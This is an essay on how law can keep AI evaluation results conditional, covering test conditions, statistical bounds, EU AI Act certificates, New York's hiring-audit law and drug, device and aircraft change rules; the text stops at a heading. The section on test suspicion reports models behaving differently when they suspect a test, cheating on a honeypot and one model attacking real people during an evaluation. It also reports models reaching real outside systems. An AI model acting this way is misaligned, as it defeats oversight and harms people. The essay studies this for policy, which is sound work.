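# How law can keep AI test results conditional instead of pass or fail

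## What an AI test result does and does not show

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. An evaluator sets the model tasks, such as answering chemistry questions or breaking into a practice computer network, and records how often it succeeds or misbehaves. AI companies evaluate their own models before release and often bring in outside firms to do the same. Some governments also have testing bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

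Evaluations are increasingly used in decisions with legal weight, such as whether a company may sell a system or a ministry may buy it. These decisions are yes or no, and a yes tends to stand until somebody withdraws it, even though the test behind it may have covered one version of one model over a few days. Regulators of drugs and aircraft have dealt with this mismatch for decades, and the same problem is starting to appear in AI law.

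### The result written out in full

With nothing omitted, a reassuring test result reads like this:

> Model version m, in configuration c, tested with effort e at time t, did not show behaviour B above threshold θ.

The version matters because companies update their models often, sometimes without changing the product's name. Configuration covers everything around the model, including its standing instructions, the tools it can use, and any safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests). Effort includes the number of attempts, the computing budget and the skill of the people writing the prompts. Behaviour B depends on the threat the evaluator considered. A test of whether a model can hack a network alone, for example, does not measure how much it would help a human hacker. A result's test conditions are the facts it depends on, namely the model version, configuration,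 tools, testing effort, threat considered and date.

Concluding that a model cannot do behavior B because it did not show B in a test requires assumptions about how hard the testers tried and how well their tasks match the real threat. Barnett and Thiergart have listed assumptions of this kind. A positive finding is more secure. If a model does B once under configuration c, then it can do B under c, whatever later tests find.

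### A worked example: the Zero Energy range

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports a positive finding from tests of three OpenAI models on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The builders of earlier ranges had planted a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route.

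Each model started on an attacker's machine with network access but no login credentials (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Its goal was to take administrative control of the research part of the network by recovering the scrambled form of the administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in all 12 of its runs (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra did it in all 11 runs that finished; an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time.

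Suppose the question is whether a criminal with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a real company. Some of the test conditions make this seem more likely and others less likely.

| Condition of the test | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Overstates the danger, since public users meet refusals and filters |
| Automated protection only, with no security team watching | Overstates it, since nobody could notice the intrusion and respond |
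| A router error gave extra starting access | Overstates it, since the models could skip the outward-facing machines |
| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, off | Overstates it |
| Security patches from before September 2026 | Overstates it for a company that patches promptly, less so for a slow one |
| Small network with no cloud services or real users | Cuts both ways: fewer ways in, but less to navigate |
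| No internet access | Probably understates it, since the models could not look things up or fetch tools |
| No human help, and a fixed budget and software set-up | Understates it |

AISI disclosed these conditions itself, and Zorz notes that caveats take up much of its technical report. The directions for patches and internet access are inferences. The router error let a model fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services directly. In effect, the models began where an attacker would be after a first successful break-in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

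The safeguards are probably the largest item in the table. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak evaluations, which try to get a model past its refusals, so roughly one request in twelve still got through. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also offers approved security professionals a version that refuses fewer requests. "GPT-6.2 Astra" therefore refers to at least three configurations with different risks: the one AISI tested, the public one and the one for vetted users.

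None of this makes the test a bad one. AISI's *Incident Report*, on an earlier episode, explains that the institute deliberately tests under permissive conditions to surface risks before they reach the public. Whether a condition weakens a result also depends on whether the model succeeded. Had GPT-6.2 Astra failed with its safeguards off, nobody defending and a head start, the failure would have been rather reassuring, because a real attacker would have faced harder conditions in all three respects. GPT-5.6 Sol did fail under those conditions, but its failure is not fully reassuring because, as AISI notes, it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) or different prompting. AISI calls its result for the two Astra models "a floor, not a ceiling".

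Most of this is lost when the result is reduced to a verdict. One example is the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The model's best run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, but the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The article itself reports the median, the disabled safeguards and the dates of the test (10 to 13 November, on a pre-release version), but people mostly repeat the headline. Thesis9 points out that some other coverage compared the model's five hours with five months for humans, although the humans spent those months building the test.

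Verdicts can also contradict each other when the underlying results do not. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI then observed GPT-6 Astra take over a hardened network in every completed run. Reduced to verdicts, these results become "cannot beat hardened targets" and "can beat hardened targets". But the tests involved different targets, different amounts of effort and quite possibly different definitions of "hardened". A regulator who saw only the verdicts would have to guess which tester was wrong, even though both may be right.

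The stated conditions of a test may also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cyber evaluations. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, then found the fourth in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. AISI describes a different error, a misconfiguration that made a cyber evaluation impossible to solve. A report that the model "did not show" the capability there would have been accurate, but it would not have been evidence that the model lacked the capability.

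### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model fails, in the sense of doing the harmful thing, with some unknown probability p each time. If n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that remains plausible after a clean test, set that chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% confidence describes the method's reliability. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run without failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

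Three hundred trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/300, or 1%, which still allows up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. That may be feasible for short questions with automatic grading, but it isn't for long tasks. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, 300 runs of a task like Zero Energy would cost about $50,000, and three million would cost about half a billion dollars. Similar arithmetic applies to successes. If the runs were independent, twelve successes out of twelve put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on that one network at no less than about 78%.

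Even in the lab, the 1% bound depends heavily on the trials being independent. Evaluators often write a few dozen scenarios and vary the wording of each. If the 300 trials are 30 scenarios with 10 variants each, and the correlation between variants of the same scenario is 0.5, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. The 300 trials are then equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 5.5%.

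Trials are even less independent in real use, because people choose the inputs and learn from one another. If the failure rate is 1% per attempt, someone who keeps trying for a harmful answer has a 63% chance of getting at least one in a hundred attempts, even if they learn nothing along the way. Once somebody finds a wording that works, others can reuse it, and every copy of the model has the same weakness. Failures then come in clusters, after long periods in which the model looks safe. The test inputs also reflect what the evaluator expected users to ask, so the 3/n bound does not cover kinds of input that nobody thought to include, however large n is.

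### When the model suspects a test

One test condition that evaluators cannot directly control is whether the model thinks it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. It also found, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), that in 96% of the episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation.

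There is less evidence on whether models act on the possibility that they are being tested than on whether they consider it. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read a model's internal states, and scored each transcript for whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The essay criticises Anthropic for offering little estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because it reasons that nothing in a simulation matters.

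*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment measuring how much a sister model, Claude Fable 5.2, changed its behaviour when told it was in a test. The task was a honeypot, meaning that it included a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line added at the top of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The post describes its findings as very tentative, after a couple of days' work, and neither condition was ordinary use. Still, a fivefold gap is large enough to exceed the statistical uncertainty in a test result. If it held elsewhere, 300 clean trials that bounded the tested rate at 1% would be consistent with a rate of about 5% when the model did not suspect a test.

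A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not discount bad results in the same way. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside its task during an AISI evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that persuades itself on poor grounds that it is in a test could do the same in real use.

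### Measurement, certificate, permission

Much of the trouble comes from confusing measurements, certificates and permissions, which have different authors and last for different lengths of time. A measurement records what happened, in this case 12 recovered passwords in 12 runs under the conditions in the table. It never becomes false, although it can become irrelevant. A certificate is somebody's statement that a product meets a requirement, and it stays true only while neither changes. A permission is a legal entitlement to do something, such as sell the product. It remains in force until its own terms or an authority end it, even if the certificate behind it is no longer true.

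A rating can quickly follow a test result, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI finished measuring on 13 November, and on 17 November OpenAI's documentation for the model rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's own risk framework. That is close to a certificate, though of danger instead of safety. A model meets OpenAI's definition of the tier if it can, without human help, develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. AISI considers that its results support the rating. The definition has no place to record test conditions, such as that nobody was defending the target or that a router error gave the attacker a head start. OpenAI itself decided to release the model, with tighter safeguards.

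Under approval regulation, roughly as Carpenter and Ezell use the term, a company may not sell until a government body agrees. That permission is a formal act, and the body can attach almost any terms to it, such as covering only version m with safeguards on. The approval is conditional if it ends, or somebody must review it, when a stated condition fails.

### The EU's high-risk regime

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the most ambitious attempt so far to build a general legal regime for AI along these lines. Apart from the practices it bans, it regulates "high-risk" systems most heavily. These are AI systems for listed uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control, and AI safety components in products, such as lifts, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess. A separate chapter of the Act covers frontier models, the most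 capable general-purpose models, although a company can build one into a high-risk system.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must run a risk management process, control data quality, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand, which amounts to naming B and θ. The Act also gives buyers some of the test conditions, because the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy the provider tested for and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

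The provider then completes a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this alone. Some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside assessment, go to a notified body, an outside organisation with EU authorisation to assess products and issue certificates. The provider then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and may sell across the Union. When the provider does its own assessment, the same company produces the measurement and vouches for it, and the law automatically permits the sale without any authority having checked.

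Providers do not yet have to do any of this. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that providers would rely on were late. As of December 2026, the rules have no track record, so evidence on how their mechanisms work in practice has to come from older fields such as medicines and aviation.

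### Five ways to keep the conditions attached

Five legal designs recur in those fields, and each addresses a particular way for a permission to come loose from its evidence:

- Approvals that expire address age. The test date recedes while the permission stands, and an end date forces somebody to look again.
- Re-testing after changes addresses drift in the version and configuration, as when a company updates a model or connects it to new tools and the old result stays on file.
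- Monitoring after release addresses failures too rare for any affordable number of trials, and those that appear only once real users choose the inputs.
- Reviews triggered by incidents address bad news that arrives and changes nothing, because nobody has a duty to reopen the approval.
- Safety cases address the unstated step from "did not show B" to "safe". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, and it obliges the company to write that step down where a checklist would let it tick a box.

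## Approvals that expire

An expiring approval has an end date, after which the holder may no longer sell or use the product unless somebody has renewed the approval. If nobody acts, the approval ends, whereas an authority that wants to end an open-ended approval has to notice a problem, build a case and defend its decision.

Approvals that expire differ in what is needed to keep them in force. Some, such as emergency orders, lapse, and the government has to issue them again. Many ordinary licences continue if the holder submits a form and a fee, which shows that the holder still exists and wants the licence but gives the authority no new information about the product. The most demanding approvals continue only if the holder supplies fresh evidence, such as a new test or an outside reassessment.

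Of these, only a renewal that requires fresh evidence addresses the problem of outdated test results. Renewal by form may even do harm, since it puts a new date on an old result. A rule that requires fresh evidence can also become a formality if nobody reviews the evidence.

### The AI Act's four- and five-year certificates

According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, certificates that notified bodies issue under the EU's AI Act expire and can be extended only after a re-assessment under the applicable procedures. Each certificate lasts for the period printed on it, up to five years for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate (the Act's Annex I) and four years for the uses listed in Annex III. The provider can ask for extensions, each subject to the same maximum. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not fix it by a set deadline, the notified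 body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate. It has to give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, did not amend Article 44. A system certified for the full four years in December 2027, when the duties on listed uses begin, could keep its certificate until December 2031. By comparison, OpenAI's models took a few months in 2026 to go from never taking over AISI's hardest practice network to taking it over in every completed run.

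Four years may be too long, but a bigger problem is that most of the listed uses will involve no certificate at all. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) show in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that providers must assess themselves, without a notified body, under points 2 to 8 of Annex III's eight points, which include education, employment and law enforcement. Article 44's time limit on certificates then does not apply, and the provider's own declaration has no end date.

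The remaining point, biometrics, is a partial exception. A provider that fully applies harmonised standards (technical standards written to match the law) or the Commission's substitute specifications may either assess itself or go to a notified body. Otherwise it generally has to use a notified body. The standards are late, so the first biometric systems may well need certificates that later ones can avoid. Good standards would then reduce the number of systems whose approval expires.

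Certificates will probably be more common for AI in regulated products, because such a system counts as high-risk only if the product law requires an outside assessment. But the amended Article 43 still lets manufacturers use any self-assessment route their product law offers, provided they apply harmonised standards that also cover all the AI requirements.

The claim that most Annex III systems have no certificate that could expire is therefore true, at least by category, since it is true of seven of the eight areas and partly true of the eighth. A substantial modification would require a new assessment, and the provider would have to keep monitoring the system, but the permission never expires just because time has passed. An exam-marking system that its maker assessed in December 2027 and never changed could lawfully still be on sale in 2040 based on the original tests.

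### New York City's one-year limit

New York City sets a much shorter interval. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool if its last bias audit was more than a year ago. The employer must also post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the tool.

In the audit, an independent auditor calculates an "impact ratio" that compares selection rates between groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's, 0.4/0.5, gives an impact ratio of 0.8. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination.

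Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. It allows an employer to use a tool with a ratio of 0.5 if the audit is recent and public, though other discrimination laws still apply. The employer may not use a tool whose audit is thirteen months old, even if its ratio is perfect. The law is close to a pure expiry rule, which makes it a useful test of the idea.

Early results were poor, or at least hard to interpret. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers in case the search had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers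 advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties. Each employer decides whether its own hiring is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

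An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has judged its tool out of scope, has hidden the report somewhere obscure on its website or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". This is a particular problem for an expiry rule, because nobody can see that an approval has lapsed without knowing that it existed, and the city keeps no public register of the audits.

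Employers may also have reasons not to publish their audits. An unfavourable audit could help someone suing for discrimination, whereas failing to post one risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and only if somebody complains. In a companion study, auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. It did not reply when the researchers asked about it, but it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

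In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for enforcement. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells bias audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.) DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", citing problems in handling complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

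The audit's most telling figures come second-hand from a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. It reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The city had received two complaints in two years. If those numbers are right, the low count of violations reflected weak checking more than employers' compliance. Complaints also seem a poor trigger for enforcing this kind of rule, because a rejected applicant can rarely know that software was involved, let alone when it was last audited.

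Enforcement may now change. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, tells clients to expect a more aggressive department, with more money and staff, under a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission. But the alert is about the department's work in general, and extra staff alone would not solve the problem of scope.

### What counts as a fresh audit

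The two studies of compliance so far provide little evidence about renewal. Wright's students searched only months after the law took effect, when hardly any audits were due for renewal. Gerchick and colleagues searched from July 2023 to early November 2024 and collected 44 audit reports covering 116 audits. They had 25 reports from 2023 and found 2024 successors for 13 of them. Some of the other twelve may not have been due yet, and some employers may have stopped using their tools. Still, the renewal rate could be as low as about half, which is not encouraging for a rule that depends entirely on renewal.

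Some of the renewed audits reported in 2024 seemed to use data from the same period as the year before. Local Law 144 counts the year from the audit, so an auditor can start a new year by recalculating old numbers. A better rule would count from the end of the period the data cover. An audit performed in July on data ending the previous December would then be valid for five months, not twelve.

The reports also left out other test conditions. They gave no version number or similar detail to show whether a tool had changed substantially between audits, which made changes in the ratios hard to interpret. An employer may rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so the audit that permits it to use the tool may include few or none of its own applicants. About one report in six used artificial test data, and in at least one the applicants' scores came from a random number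 generator. Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the old web address, overwriting the previous one, so readers could no longer check what had changed.

A shorter interval would fix none of these problems. A regulator would do better to specify what the new evidence must contain, starting with the tool's version and the dates of the data, and to require employers to keep old reports online. Gerchick and colleagues recommend all of these measures, along with a central public archive.

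### Drugs and medical devices

Medicines law has used expiry dates for much longer. Under Regulation (EC) No 726/2004, which governs medicines licensed centrally in the EU, an ordinary marketing authorisation lasts five years. To renew it, the company submits an updated file and the European Medicines Agency re-evaluates the balance of benefits and risks. After one renewal the authorisation normally has no end date, although the Commission can order a second five-year period if safety monitoring justifies one.

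The EU grants conditional marketing authorisations for drugs that meet an unmet medical need before the company has complete clinical data. The approval lasts one year at a time while important studies are outstanding, five years once the file is complete, and has no fixed limit after the drug has been through a renewal. The AI Act instead bases its maximum period on whether a system falls under Annex I or Annex III, regardless of how much testing the system has had.

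Regulators have started to doubt whether even the five-year renewal is worth the work. In April 2023 the Commission proposed abolishing it for most medicines, largely to reduce the administrative burden. The case for doing so is fairly good for an established drug, because companies already have to report side effects continuously and the authorities can suspend a drug at any time. A review on a fixed date mostly covers what the authorities have already seen.

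For devices such as pacemakers and blood tests, a notified body certifies the riskier ones for up to five years, but the bodies have disagreed about what renewal involves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) describes practices ranging from a targeted look at a few documents to a near repeat of the first assessment. The cost and time of renewal therefore varied widely depending on which body a manufacturer had hired.

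Under the regulation adopted in May 2026, notified bodies should concentrate at re-certification on what has changed since the initial assessment, rather than repeat it: evidence from post-market monitoring, changes to the device, updates to the risk analysis and progress in the state of the art. They should also look at earlier failings in the manufacturer's quality management and what the manufacturer did about them. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed going further, by replacing the five-year limit on device certificates with periodic reviews. The May regulation still contains detailed rules for re-certification, so the fixed expiry dates were still in place at that point.

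Assessment capacity has also been a problem. When the EU replaced its old medical device rules, certificates issued under them were due to expire faster than notified bodies could assess the devices under the new ones. Because hospitals faced shortages, Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2023/607, which gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. An expiry date is supposed to take effect without anyone acting, but legislators will postpone it if enforcing it would take useful products away from patients.

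This experience counts against fixed renewals, though less heavily for AI than for drugs. The argument for dropping them holds only if the product changes slowly and monitoring works. Unlike a drug, an AI system can gain new abilities when people find better ways to use it, and the EU's monitoring of high-risk AI has not begun. The lesson about capacity still applies to AI. The 2026 device regulation gives notified bodies up to 30 days to review an application and sign the contract, 120 days to audit the manufacturer's quality management (with up to 90 days for checking the product, normally in parallel) and 20 days to issue the certificate. That adds up to 170 days, not counting pauses for questions, which is too long to support renewal every three months.

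### How much the interval matters

A simple model, for illustration only, shows what is at stake in choosing the interval. Suppose a test result is valid on the day of renewal, and that something then invalidates it at random, at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that it is still valid after t years is e^(−λt). Suppose also that nobody notices until the next renewal, after T years, and that the renewal always puts things right. Averaging over the whole period, the share of time that people spend relying on an invalid result is

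1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT).

If half of the results are invalid after a year (a half-life of one year), λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. The share is 66% with renewal every four years, 28% with annual renewal and 8% with renewal every three months. The table also includes a shorter and a longer half-life.

| Half-life of a result | Renewal every 4 years | Every year | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 91% | 66% | 28% |
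| 1 year | 66% | 28% | 8% |
| 5 years | 23% | 7% | 2% |

The half-lives are assumptions, so a regulator who wanted to use the model would have to estimate them separately for each kind of result. In the model, only the ratio of interval to half-life matters, so a four-year interval is tolerable for a result that stays valid for decades but nearly useless for one that stays valid for months.

Shorter is not always better, because every renewal costs money and staff time. When T is short compared with the half-life, the share of time spent on an invalid result is roughly λT/2. If a renewal costs c, and a full year of relying on an invalid result does harm worth h, the yearly total is about c/T + hλT/2. That is lowest when

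T = √(2c/(hλ)).

If a test result has a half-life of one year and the harm is worth ten times the cost of a renewal, the best renewal interval is about half a year. The interval varies with the square root of the half-life, so a result that decays four times as fast justifies renewing only twice as often. Cutting the cost of a renewal to a quarter also halves the interval, which is a good reason to automate whatever part of a re-test a computer can run.

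The least realistic assumption is that a renewal always finds the problem. Suppose each annual renewal catches only half of the results that have become invalid, and the rest carry over into the next year. With a one-year half-life, the share of time spent on invalid results settles at about 52% instead of 28%. If renewal only involves filling in a form, it catches nothing, and the share climbs towards 100% however often renewal is required. Some of New York's annual audits would be close to that extreme because they reuse data. But monitoring that catches failures between renewals would lower every figure in the table, which is essentially the medicine regulators' argument.

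### Whether an unchanged model's result can go stale

Expiry dates assume that test results become less reliable over time even when the product stays the same. This sounds odd, since a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) do not wear out like an aircraft part. If a company changes the model, a rule requiring re-testing can deal with that, so an expiry date might seem to add nothing.

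But "did not show behaviour B" also depends on how hard the tester tried and which threat they considered, and both can become outdated. Someone may discover a prompt that gets more out of the same model, connect it to a tool that did not exist at the time of the test, or build software that lets it work on a task for days. AISI attached a caveat of this kind to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. A safeguard that held against hobbyists one year may also face organised criminals the next.

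A hiring tool's test results can go out of date even when the software stays the same, because an impact ratio depends on the applicants and the employer's cut-off score as well as the tool. If the employer starts recruiting from different universities or raises the cut-off, last year's ratio no longer describes this year's hiring. The device regulation similarly has notified bodies consider the state of the art at renewal, since a device can fall behind without changing.

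An expiry date makes most sense for the reassuring results that permissions are based on, because a finding that an unchanged model is dangerous does not go out of date in the same way. Letting a warning expire on the same schedule would be a mistake, unless the company has changed the model or its safeguards and can show that the change worked.

It is much harder to say how quickly the reassuring results go out of date, and a figure for AI progress in general may not answer that. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of task AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow roughly tenfold in a year. Length here means how long a skilled person would need for the task, and most of the tasks involve software.

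However, the figure describes progress across successive models, while a certificate covers only one. A model certified in January does not become ten times as capable by the following January, so 3.6 months is the wrong half-life for the formula above. METR's trend affects the certified model only indirectly. Newer models can make its test result less reliable by helping people find weaknesses in its safeguards or write better prompts for it. They can also make the older model matter less, because a criminal who can use a stronger model has little reason to use the older one. Which effect is larger depends on the threat and on whether the stronger models are openly available.

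A sensible renewal for an unchanged model would therefore be narrower than the first assessment. The evaluator could keep the model and configuration fixed, repeat the tests with the best current prompts and tools, and add tests for threats that have appeared since. The Commission now asks for something similar with devices. Article 44 of the AI Act is less clear, because a "re-assessment in accordance with the applicable conformity assessment procedures" could mean a targeted review or the whole procedure again. If notified bodies interpret it differently from one another, as they did with devices, providers will face the same unpredictable costs, and there will be pressure to end AI renewals before anyone has learned whether they work.

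## Re-testing after a model or its use changes

An expiry date suits a product that stays the same while the world around it changes, but AI products rarely stay the same for long. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on research by the policy organisation The Future Society, covers 143 updates that five AI developers announced between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers judged that 61.1% of the updates could raise systemic risk and that 4.8% were mainly about safety and security. They defined risk broadly, counting new features and wider distribution as well as stronger abilities, so the 61.1% figure does not mean that most updates were dangerous. It still amounts to about five updates a month across the five companies that a safety tester would want to know about.

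The law has to specify which changes to an AI system mean that earlier test results no longer apply to the version in use. Repeating every test after every update would be unworkable, but with no re-testing, the permission would still be based on a version that no longer exists. A substantial modification is a change large enough, under a given law's definition, to require a new assessment or disclosure.

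The obvious reason to re-test a model is a change to its weights, for instance when a company fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples). Fine-tuning can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, because the same weights produce all of the model's behaviour. A change of configuration can matter just as much. Switching off a filter, rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) or connecting the model to email may invalidate a test result even if the weights stay the same.

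A product's use may change while the product stays the same. If a hospital starts asking a customer-service chatbot about drug doses, every earlier measurement is still correct, but the evaluator didn't test how the chatbot answers such questions. The maker may not know about the change, because the customer made it.

Many companies build products on a model that somebody else updates, so the holder of an approval may not know that its product has changed. A re-testing rule would have to make suppliers announce updates, and preferably make them keep the old version running until customers have tested the new one.

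### Drugs: sorting by potential harm

American drug makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every change to the conditions in an approved new drug application (NDA), beyond the variations that the application already allows. This rule is section 314.70 of the federal drug regulations, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (eCFR). It sorts manufacturing changes into three tiers by how likely they are to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in ways that matter for safety or effectiveness.

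| Tier | Potential for harm | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Substantial | File a supplement and wait for approval | A different sterilisation method |
| Moderate | Moderate | File a supplement and wait 30 days, or for some changes not wait at all | New packaging that does not affect the drug's quality |
| Minor | Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | Replacing a machine with one of the same design |

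The FDA (2004) listed four reporting routes when it adopted the rule, because the middle tier splits in two. On the 30-day route, the company may go ahead if it hears nothing from the FDA in that time. If the FDA replies within the 30 days that information is missing or that the change is a major one, the company must hold the product back. If the agency later rejects a change that is already on the market, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug.

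The tiers determine who reviews a change and when, but the company must assess the effects of every manufacturing change, including minor ones, before it distributes the product.

Tiers would be less reliable for AI because someone has to choose a change's tier before knowing what the change does. Chemists have a fair idea of which steps in a synthesis affect impurities, but AI developers know much less about which training changes affect which behaviours, so they would put more changes in the wrong tier.

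### Aircraft: adding up the changes

A type certificate is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) approval of an aircraft's design. Manufacturers can alter a certified design without starting again. In 2000, the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* tightened the rules for such changes because manufacturers were increasingly making multiple changes to old designs instead of creating new ones. According to a 2013 FAA notice with the same title, the problem was that small approved changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product.

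Under the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The manufacturer can get a minor change approved, by a method the FAA accepts, before submitting any data. For a major change, the manufacturer must show that the change and all the areas it affects meet the requirements.

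Under the changed product rule, section 21.101, the current requirements apply by default. A manufacturer may use older requirements for areas that the change does not affect, for areas where the current ones would be impractical or add little safety, or when the FAA finds that the change is not "significant". The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate when a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again.

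Two parts of the test for significance would be useful for AI. First, the FAA considers each change together with all relevant earlier ones, so a manufacturer gains nothing by dividing a large change into small ones. Second, a change is automatically significant if the assumptions used for certification no longer hold. An AI evaluator's test conditions are assumptions of this kind, such as no internet access, safeguards on, or a particular threat. It is fairly simple to check whether a change breaks one of these assumptions if the approval records them, but impossible if it records only a pass.

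Aviation shows that the idea is still hard to apply. Congress called for a review of the rule after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the FAA set up a committee of outside experts in 2024. Twenty-six years after the rule took its present form, the committee's latest report, the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), recommends that the agency clearly define "assumptions used for certification". Foreign and American regulators had criticised one of the committee's earlier definitions, saying it would probably add subjectivity and might reduce the number of changes that count as significant. None of the committee's recommendations is law yet.

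### Medical AI: approving changes in advance

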